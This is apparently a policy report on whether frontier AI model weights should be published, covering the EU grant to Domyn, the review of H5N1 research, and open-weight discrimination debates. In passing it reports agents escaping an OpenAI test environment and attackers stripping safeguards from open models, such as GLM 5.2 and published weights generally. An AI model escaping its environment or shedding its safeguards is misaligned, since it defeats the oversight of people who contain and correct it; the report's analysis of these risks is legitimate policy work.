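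Domyn had begun training by late October and planned to present the model in June 2027, shortly before its one-year deadline, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times interview with Sharka. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) puts the model's size at about 500 billion parameters.

The public terms call for openness but don't name a licence, so Domyn might choose a permissive one or one that restricts some uses. Sharka's promise of a reproducible model goes further than the terms because it also covers the data and training methods. That may be hard to deliver, because Domyn is seeking data agreements with governments and other institutions, and some of them may not want their data published.

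An earlier EU competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, gave winners more choice. It required models of at least 30 billion parameters within 12 months. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours of processor time, and had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, and the operators of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland.

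| Award | Public support | Model size | Duty to publish | Could a bad test result keep the weights private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Computing time worth about €3 million | 176 billion parameters | The project's own aim | Yes, if the project had changed its mind |
| Large AI Grand Challenge | €1 million and 8 million processor hours, shared | At least 30 billion | Open weights or research findings | Yes, the winner could publish findings instead |
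| Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 2026 | Up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC capacity for a year | At least 400 billion | Open weights and architecture | The announcements provide no exception |

The earlier competition's alternative to publication probably had nothing to do with safety, since a start-up might have wanted to sell its model. But the alternative would also have let a winner withhold a dangerous model and still meet its obligations. The newer competition dropped it and raised the minimum model size more than thirteenfold.

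### Whether a bad evaluation would release the winner

The announcements refer applicants to a separate guide, and that guide or the grant agreement could contain an exception to the requirement to publish the weights. The published conditions contain only an indirect exception, because the winner must also comply with the AI Act. If tests found a systemic risk that Domyn couldn't reduce, publishing the weights could break the Act, and Domyn could argue that the grant doesn't require it to break the law.

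That argument depends on the model falling under the Act's rules for systemic risk, and it may not. The competition favoured mixture-of-experts designs, and the rule of thumb for training compute counts only their active parameters. Domyn trained its small Domyn Edge model on 13 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for EUROPA, the model would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only with about 128 billion active parameters, a quarter of the total. Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8 activate 4 or 5 percent of their parameters. At 5 percent, training EUROPA would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

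A model of that kind would need no systemic-risk evaluation under the Act unless the Commission classified it as a systemic-risk model for another reason. Compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, and Domyn could test the model anyway, but there might be no formal result that could conflict with its promise to publish the weights. If the model crosses the threshold, Domyn will have to notify the Commission after already making that promise. Early talks could then improve the safeguards, as Recital 112 intends, but couldn't easily change the release decision.

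Domyn would also be judging its own model, and Sharka publicly doubts his competitors' warnings. VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, quotes the complaint that "this is a big lie that is driving an unreasonable conversation." Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Domyn has a commercial interest in the question, and it has now staked its reputation on publishing its model.

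### Public money and the loss of the choice

The simplest reason for the condition is that taxpayers funded the supercomputers, so a private company shouldn't be able to use them to build a product and then charge public bodies for access. aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* notes that privately funded developers have no such obligations. It also points to Aleph Alpha, a German company whose purchase by the Canadian firm Cohere in April 2026 raised doubts about whether its commitments to European independence would last. Weights that are already public would remain available after a takeover of the company that made them.

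Advance notice also lets users, such as a ministry that works in Maltese or Lithuanian, plan a service around EUROPA before the model exists and count on keeping the model. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* describes the project as a way to ensure that nobody can cut off access, and cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign users as one reason for concern. Sharka compares a Europe that builds only applications to a country with the best factories and no electricity of its own. Italy and Czechia have already made use of open weights by restricting remote use of DeepSeek's hosted models while allowing organisations to run the same models locally.

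Suppose, in the earlier worked example, that early planning raises the gain from a safe model by a fifth, from 10 to 12, and that only an unconditional promise makes this possible. Committing to publish is then the best choice if the risk that the model is dangerous is below about 4.6 percent, up from 2.3 percent. But users can also plan on the basis of a promise to publish if the model passes stated tests. If they gain the same fifth from that, the limit falls back to about 2.8 percent. The benefits of planning are therefore a good reason to make a promise early, but only a weak reason to make it unconditional.

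The more capable the winner's model is, the more risk the missing exception creates. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* estimates that Mistral's models trail the leading American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months on standard benchmarks. If EUROPA is that far behind, attackers will already have better open models and its release will add little danger. But the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets the goal of a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks.

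The same Centre for Future Generations paper supports using public compute to encourage openness, and suggests preferential treatment for applicants who propose open-source approaches. But it opposes blanket requirements and recommends that developers earn openness in proportion to the safety they can demonstrate, partly because one serious incident involving an open model could provoke restrictions that damage open development as a whole. An incident with an EU-funded model would be especially embarrassing.

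As with the Manhattan Institute's schedule, an exception could give Domyn a reason to fail the evaluation, since it would then have a large private model to sell. The grant could prevent this by requiring Domyn to give EuroHPC a copy of the weights if the model failed. EuroHPC could then host the model for public bodies and vetted researchers, which would give taxpayers some return. A foreign government couldn't switch the model off, but users would depend on a European host and couldn't run the model themselves.

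The Commission could decide who judges the tests without reopening the competition. Domyn may not need a formal exception if the results are good, but agreeing on one before June 2027 would be easier than negotiating after a bad result. By the time a bad result came in, the year of computing time would be almost over, and governments would have contributed data to a model they expected to download.

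Some European developers publish without any such duty. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, trained its small Olala mini model entirely on European supercomputers, including Jean Zay, and is releasing the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. Its chief executive, Octave Klaba, said that the company couldn't rely on other laboratories' generosity in sharing their models. Commercial interest was enough to get this 7-billion-parameter model published. A developer with a model near the frontier has more to lose by giving it away, so a duty to publish has the greatest effect on the models whose test results matter most.

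## Influenza research: review moved from publication to funding

Governments had to decide when to review dangerous knowledge long before they considered model weights. Some virus research could help people prepare for an epidemic but also help someone cause one, so officials call it dual-use. In 2011 and 2012 the US government reviewed two influenza studies after the scientists had finished them. It has since moved most of this review to when scientists apply for funding, and in July 2026 it adopted a policy that ends federal funding for the riskiest work.

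### Two finished papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily among them, but by 2011 about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died. That year two teams, one under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, found that versions altered in the laboratory could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

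Before either journal published, the government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the potential harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefit of full publication, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. Butler and Ledford (2012), in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, report that the board also feared a detailed paper might prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, which could lead to an accident.

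The health department passed the advice to the scientists and editors as a non-binding recommendation, and Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre.

Some of Fouchier's findings were already public when the board first asked Science for cuts on 30 November. He had described them at a scientific conference in September 2011 and then to journalists, as Science's editor noted in a statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The journals' editors and reviewers had also read the full manuscripts by the time of the request. The board wanted the main conclusion published, so the cuts could protect only the details, and it later noted that both teams had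 used well-known techniques.

On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other H5N1 researchers agreed to suspend the most worrying experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, the scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results. They then revised both papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

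The majority had several reasons for changing its mind:

- The revised papers didn't seem to give enough information for misuse in the near future.
- New evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.
- Other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to hold back useful health information.

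The six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's revised paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that health officials could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The government accepted the majority's advice in April. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

The journals' decision to hold the papers back was reversible, so the board could hear new evidence in the four months between its two recommendations, including a classified security briefing, and still choose. Besides the evidence about danger, the board also considered its fear of offending other countries, a form of the pressure that builds up once results exist.

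The board also had no secure way to share the details only with people who needed them for public health. In December the government had said it was building one, but in March the board still found a "pressing need" for such a system and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without it, the journals could either give everyone the details or withhold them from health officials who might have used them.

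### Earlier review, step by step

The board itself argued that scientists and funders should identify problems early in the research, not when "a manuscript is ready for publication". The government had issued a policy on this principle in 2012, the day before the board reversed itself. The policy required federal agencies to check research they funded, or were considering funding, against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. If a project matched, the agency and the scientists had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions similar duties.

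In October 2014 the White House went further and paused new federal funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The immediate cause was a series of accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, so the pause was more about the safety of the work than about publication.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework based on White House guidance from that January. If NIH "reasonably anticipated" that proposed work would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it now had to refer the proposal to a department panel before funding it. The panel's criteria included whether the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, so it considered publication before NIH funded the work.

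A policy released in 2024 combined the two lines of review and required both the funding agency and its parent department to examine the riskiest proposals. The U.S. government's implementation guidance also includes advice on communicating findings, so officials didn't expect early review to settle everything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the policy was due to take effect in May 2025, with the 2017 guidance remaining in place until then.

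On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and replace that policy. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) records that the agency stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. NIH also announced that it would suspend current projects, and in June it gave scientists until the end of the month to review their own work.

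The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bars agencies from funding research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the research could also do serious harm to society. Agencies may fund research that could have such an outcome only after an independent body has reviewed it and found that it isn't prohibited. The body should normally finish within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

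The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Measure | What it did | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy on dual-use research | Agencies checked proposed and current projects against a list | The July 2026 policy replaced it |
| 2014 funding pause | Stopped new money for certain virus experiments | Ended in December 2017 |
| 2017 framework | A panel reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding | The July 2026 policy replaced it |
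| 2024 policy | Agency and department reviewed proposals before funding | The July 2026 policy replaced it |
| May 2025 executive order | Suspended funding and ordered a new policy | In force, with projects still on hold |
| July 2026 policy | Bans funding for one group and reviews another | Issued, but awaiting NIH's detailed rules |

### What early review achieved

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the health department's 2017 panel had reviewed only three projects, two of them from the laboratories behind the 2011 papers. Few scientists may propose such work, or NIH and its applicants may read the definition narrowly. The auditors found a reason to suspect the second explanation, because the department had not explained how likely an outcome had to be before anyone should "reasonably anticipate" it.

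The 2014 pause initially stopped about 20 projects, and NIH let roughly half of them continue after a closer look. The broad definition covered work that officials later thought acceptable, but they examined almost nothing when they used a narrower one.

Results were also hard to predict. The two teams in 2011 were looking for ways the virus could adapt to mammals, but nobody knew beforehand whether it could. NIH decided that research on bat coronaviruses by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance fell outside the 2014 pause, but required EcoHealth, as a condition of the grant, to report at once if its altered viruses exceeded a stated limit. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that one experiment had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. Even with a limit set in advance, someone still had to check the results.

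Under the July 2026 policy, if work may have entered the prohibited group, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise or report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Because the definition includes research that "achieves" a prohibited outcome, a project that passed review can become ineligible for funding if it unexpectedly produces one.

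Complaints of vagueness have continued. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, called the earlier rules "multiple, complex and subjective" when it presented the new policy in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the new wording will complicate matters. A lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), notes that the line between the two groups decides whether a project can receive money, and that no list of pathogens determines where that line falls. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain projects, because no list could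 anticipate everything biologists might do. He reads the ban as covering experiments like those of 2011.

The 2025 order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took 441. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until the agency has its own rules, which were due by mid-November. The 24 November version of Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still told researchers to watch for them. By then, some projects had waited about 17 months without a final answer. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiologists' society ASM said that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

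This record gives mixed support to early review. Early review stopped or changed some work before dangerous results existed, which reviewing a finished paper could not have done. The record also shows that an authority can decide earlier without having the information to decide well.

### How far the comparison holds

Nobody can take back a published paper or published weights, and in both fields the people who approve the work have to guess what it will produce. But the reasons for moving the review of influenza research from publication to funding apply only partly to AI.

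Anyone who has read a scientific finding can pass on its main points. By the time the board met in 2011, conference audiences, journalists, editors and reviewers knew some or all of the influenza results. Nobody can memorise the weights of a large model, so refusing to publish them after training can still keep them secret, provided that nobody steals the files. Training methods are more like the influenza results, because staff can take a new technique to another company even if the weights are never published.

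An authority can also learn more about a model by waiting until it is trained. The board couldn't safely test whether a malicious reader would succeed with Fouchier's paper, so it had to rely on judgement, and 18 experts split two to one over the same manuscript. With a trained model, testers can run a worst-case fine-tuning test and measure the result. This gives the authority evidence that the board lacked, although such tests miss things, as OpenAI's researchers admitted about gpt-oss.

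Hosted access offers the middle course between publishing and withholding that the board wanted in 2012. A health agency can't use a laboratory method without learning it, but it can use a model without receiving the weights. This weakens the case for deciding before training, because a developer can withhold the weights and still let others use the model.

Another reason to review influenza research early is that a virus can escape from a laboratory before anyone writes a paper, and accidents led to the 2014 pause. AI models can also do harm before release, as happened when agents escaped an OpenAI test environment in 2026. This supports checking a developer's security and test procedures at training approval, but it doesn't show that the authority should decide then whether the developer may publish the weights.

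The nearest AI equivalent of the July 2026 ban would be refusing permission to train a model. A commitment to withhold its weights is different, because the developer still creates the model and must guard it. The US government still expects some review at publication for research that goes ahead. A plan to reduce risk can require scientists to alert a journal before submitting a paper, and the policy encourages editors to consider stricter review for such manuscripts. Those measures depend on journals choosing to cooperate, much as the board's advice did in 2011.

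The government's power over this research also comes mainly from funding it. The July policy covers federally funded work and leaves privately funded research to possible later legislation, although institutions that take federal money must report risky projects they fund in other ways. Private companies pay for most of the largest AI training runs, so a rule attached to grants would not cover them. The EU's award of computing time to Domyn is closer to the American arrangement, and the EU required publication as a condition of the award.

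An AI authority would at least find it easier to decide which projects to review. Scientists and officials have argued for years about what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, whereas a developer can estimate from its plan how many FLOP a run will use. That number is a poor guide to danger, but using it to trigger review makes it harder for an applicant to decide that the rule doesn't apply.

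## The claim that withholding commitments discriminate against open developers

A compute threshold applies to every developer whose training run crosses it, but a commitment to withhold the weights restricts only developers that wanted to publish them. Anthropic sells hosted access and could make that commitment without changing its plans, while Moonshot would have to give up releases like Kimi K3. Developers of open models and their allies object that such rules sort developers by how they distribute a model, impose duties that only a hosted provider can meet, and protect the companies that already lead the market.

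### Sorting developers by distribution method

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories in Nvidia's first version included Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's later version has more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

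The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and reject the assumption that closed systems are safer by default.

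*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, makes a similar argument. It describes open and closed release as choices about engineering and distribution, and says that "treating openness itself as the threat" addresses no actual risk.

This objection applies most strongly to a commitment to withhold, because nobody can have demonstrated a harm from a model that doesn't exist yet. But the letter could mean two things by a demonstrated harm. If the harm must already have happened, the evidence will come after the weights are public and nobody can recall them. If a test result is enough, an authority can satisfy the signatories by waiting for the tests, as a deferred decision requires.

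R Street also doubts that keeping one model private keeps its abilities out of reach. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos, a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected organisations. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle achieved comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. The comparison is weakened because both firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, so they presumably knew there was something to find.

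Another of R Street's examples supports both sides. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was soon nearly as good as leading American models at finding vulnerabilities. R Street cites it to show that American restrictions send users elsewhere. R Street also reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove the model's safety controls, which is the danger that concerns supporters of withholding.

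### Duties that only a hosted provider can meet

A rule that applies equally to all developers can still be much harder for some to follow. AI Frontiers published the fullest version of this argument in an August 2025 essay, which says precaution "disproportionately chills" open development. Open and closed developers face the same export controls, licensing and vague liability rules, but closed developers can comply more easily because they keep control of their models, while open developers cannot control the copies.

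Critics of California's SB 1047 made the point more bluntly. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* said that the bill "requires the impossible from open-source developers". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* said that a developer responsible for every modified copy might be able to comply only by not publishing the model.

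Some of the bill's supporters replied that it should work this way. They argued that if a developer can't stop strangers from removing a model's safeguards, its inability to comply is evidence of the risk. AI Frontiers accepts part of this argument, agreeing that an open model is easier to misuse or modify than an equivalent closed one.

The reply fails when a duty prescribes a method instead of a result. For example, a duty to monitor users excludes every open-weight model, including harmless ones. But a duty to keep a model from giving substantial help to someone planning a biological attack allows other methods, such as filtering the training data, which an open developer can also use.

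AI Frontiers also argues that governments should be more confident in the evidence before they restrict anything. It says risk depends on how sure people are of their estimates, as well as on the probability and size of the harm. By that standard, a rule that takes effect before training is the hardest to justify, because forecasts are least reliable then. But uncertainty doesn't always favour release. A very large possible loss can justify withholding the weights even when its probability is small, as in the earlier worked example.

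### Protecting companies that already lead

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules that "penalize" open-weight systems would "privilege" closed ones. It adds that if a few closed providers dominate American AI, they may capture their regulators and obtain policies that keep new companies out. R Street objects in passing to "regimes that favor incumbent companies", and AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which businesses rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

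Withholding could benefit those firms by reducing price competition. Once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If the weights stay private, the developer decides who may sell access and on what terms. A rule that kept every powerful model private would therefore remove this source of competition, whatever its purpose.

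However, the developers that can train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP are mostly large companies, including Meta and Google, which publish weights. Smaller businesses that use open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because a commitment to withhold weights denies them a model they could have run and adapted, and they have no say in whether a developer makes the commitment.

### Where the word "discrimination" comes from

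The letter, the Brookings commentary, the AI Frontiers essay and R Street's article oppose bans, licences, liability rules and export controls. None of them discusses a promise that an authority demands before training, so calling a commitment to withhold weights discriminatory applies their arguments to a rule they don't cover. Instead of "discrimination", they use the terms "prohibit", "premature restrictions", "penalize", "privilege", "significant disadvantage" and "favor".

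The word "discriminate" does appear in the Open Source Definition, the conditions the non-profit Open Source Initiative uses to judge whether a software licence counts as open source. One condition forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups. Another forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence can't exclude the military, abortion clinics or commercial users. BLOOM's licence, which banned a list of harmful uses, would fail the second condition.

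These conditions govern what a copyright owner may write in a licence while still calling the software open source. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, used the definition this way when it listed the terms of Meta's Llama 3.2 licence that violated the definition. A government that forbids publication isn't writing a licence, so it can't violate the definition. The Open Source Initiative accepts in its notes that some countries restrict software exports. A licence may remind users to obey those laws, but it can't include the restrictions among its terms.

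The definition is still relevant to compromises such as a defender-first window. A developer that gives weights only to vetted security teams discriminates between persons in the definition's sense, even if no regulator required it to. Many supporters of open source would therefore not consider such a window open release, even if it improved security, unless the public got the weights at the end.

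### Amodei's answer

Anthropic didn't sign the July letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

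He proposed instead that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

That sentence concedes the main objection to a blanket commitment to withhold weights, which is that it decides the question in advance. Amodei, one of the best-known critics of open weights, asks in his post for a test before release rather than a promise before training. He and the letter's signatories disagree about what governments should require, but neither side argued for a blanket commitment, which would be the easiest kind of rule to call discriminatory.

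Amodei disputed the letter's assertions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute. He thought the opposite of the letter's view was at least as likely, and wanted tests to settle the question. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a health system would respond, so they wouldn't resolve all of the disagreement.

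Mike Masnick, who runs the technology news site Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good (*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026). How fair the accusation is depends on what the tests would require. If a model could pass only with restrictions on who may modify it, the test would amount to a ban on open weights.

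The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to testing and approval in general. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he predicted models would queue for approval and American companies would fall behind, since China wouldn't adopt the same limits. Amodei accepts the premise about China, and wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. Until testing is global, an American test would put American open developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, even if it treated every American company alike.

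### Money on both sides

Anthropic would gain from limits on open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to go public, and charges premium prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying privately to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. Amodei's post denies only that Anthropic has advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category, so the report and the denial could both be accurate.

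The signatories have interests too. The Decoder notes that most of them do business in open models, that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their own services, and that many want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open models. OpenAI and Google still depend on closed models, but they signed the letter within days of publication, after their absence had attracted attention. They gave up little by signing, because the letter places no obligations on its signatories.

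These interests are a reason to check the claims each side makes about its own products, but they don't show which side is right. A proposal deserves more credit when it would bind its author, and Anthropic would have to submit its own models to the tests Amodei wants. But Anthropic could also afford those tests more easily than most developers, which is one of the main worries of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

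### Three meanings of unequal treatment

People who call a rule discriminatory may mean that its wording singles out a group, that it burdens one group more than another, or that it treats equally dangerous models differently. The last is the most serious accusation against a safety rule, because a rule based on distribution method would be arbitrary if that method made no difference to danger. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, comes close to this view in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to NTIA, which calls the distinction between open and closed models "somewhat arbitrary".

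For a single finished model, the distinction between publishing the weights and hosting the model isn't arbitrary, because publishing ends the developer's control, as the July letter concedes. But it is a poor way to compare the danger of different models. A hosted model that is excellent at writing exploits may be more dangerous than a published one that can barely program. When an authority approves a training run, it knows how the developer plans to distribute the model but not what the model will be able to do.

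| Design | Wording | Burden | Models that are equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to withhold | Singles out publication | Falls only on developers that wanted to publish | A harmless model stays private along with dangerous ones |
| Commitment to publish | Singles out hosted-only release | Falls on developers that sell exclusive access | A dangerous model goes out along with harmless ones |
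| Deferred decision | Singles out publication, unless hosted launches also wait | A delay, worse for developers without a hosted service | Depends on how the authority uses its discretion |
| Conditional commitment | Can set one limit for every kind of release | More tests for open developers, and probably more failures | Same result, if the criteria measure danger well |

An authority could make a commitment to withhold weights formally neutral by requiring every developer above the threshold to sign it. This would change little, because the commitment would still harm only the developers whose business depends on releasing weights.

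In the earlier worked example, with a 20 percent risk, a blanket rule refuses 80 safe models out of every 100 models considered. Testing refuses eight safe models, although it also lets some dangerous ones through. The blanket rule never gives developers a chance to show that their model is safe.

Economists use the term "statistical discrimination" for judging an individual by the average of its group, as insurers do when they charge young drivers more. This is easier to defend when information about the individual is unavailable or very expensive. Tests of the finished model will provide that information within months, for a small part of the cost of training it, so a blanket commitment to withhold weights is hard to defend. It is easier to defend if the tests are unreliable or if nearly every model above the threshold would be too dangerous to publish.

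A developer that promises to withhold a model's weights has less reason to complain of discrimination if the authority would also have approved a run prepared for open release.

### How an equal test can produce unequal results

Suppose an authority limits the help a model may give attackers to 20 units on some scale. A developer trains a model that would give 40 without safeguards. If the developer hosts the model, it refuses many requests and classifiers block others, so attackers get 10 and the model passes. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the refusals and run the model without the classifiers, so they get the full 40 and the model fails. The same limit applies to both kinds of release, and the results differ because attackers can get more help from the published version.

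This can happen with a real model. Meta cleared Muse Spark in April only after adding safeguards, some of which wouldn't work on copies of the model run by other people.

The authority could instead test every model with its safeguards off. The model in the example would then fail as a hosted service too. But closed developers would get no credit for protections that work, and this test would have kept Muse Spark out of Meta's own assistant. Amodei doesn't specify in his post which kind of test he wants. Whether open developers would fail more often than closed ones depends on that choice.

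An open developer can pass either test by making the underlying model safer. If filtering lowered the model's score without safeguards from 40 to 15, it would pass in both forms. Modular training, which Amodei's post mentions as a promising method, aims at the same result. Open developers would then have to give up some abilities that a closed competitor could keep and sell to approved customers. The burden is still unequal, but here it reduces risk. The inequality is harder to remove in cybersecurity, where filtering may be unable to separate attack from defence.

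Testing costs also burden developers unequally. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) considers equal testing defensible in principle, but warns that a wealthy laboratory can afford it more easily than a small open-source team. Worst-case fine-tuning tests, which open developers need most, add to the cost. If simulating an attacker like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests cost $3 million, it would add 0.3 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 30 percent to the cost of a $10 million run.

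Anthropic's answer to this is a capability threshold that exempts smaller developers. Mishcon calls it "the right structure" but adds that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. The threshold wouldn't help a small team whose model turned out to be very capable. An authority could run that team's test or pay for it, which would remove most of the difference in cost without lowering the standard.

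The length of the test also affects developers differently. If the release decision is deferred but hosted use is allowed in the meantime, a closed developer earns money from the first day. An open developer with a hosted service can do the same, as Moonshot did for eleven days, but a university group without servers has to wait for the decision.

### Rules that favour open models

Governments that treat open and closed models differently often favour the open ones. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold have fewer duties. China's draft rules would set an easier licence for publishing weights than for giving them to a single foreign customer. The US government's voluntary tests leave out open-weight models.

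The American exclusion treats developers differently according to how they distribute their models, before anyone has shown a risk. The signatories of the July letter object to the same kind of distinction, but this one burdens closed developers. The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* reports that five Democratic senators wrote to Trump on 4 August, the day officials announced the exclusion, asking for a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. They complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable.

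Open-weight models that are excluded from review at first may face it later if their capabilities jump, according to China's state news agency Xinhua, which relayed American press reports. That would move the administration from a rule about distribution towards one about capability. Mishcon thinks capability tests are easier to justify in law than any rule based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm, not about how a model is licensed.

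### Free speech in American courts

The legal argument with the most case law behind it is that publishing weights is speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that discriminate against a viewpoint, and of prior restraint, which means making people get permission before they publish. A commitment to withhold doesn't target any viewpoint, but it does restrain publication in advance, so opponents rely mainly on cases about export licences for encryption software.

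Rozenshtein (2024) retells the first of them in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish its source code or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. The appeals court agreed that source code can be protected speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It explicitly did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

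The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that encryption source code is protected. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any message.

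Rozenshtein argues that model weights fall outside this protection. Programmers can read source code, but even experts can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, and people distribute weights mainly so that machines can run them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who wrote that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that this doesn't make the padlock speech.

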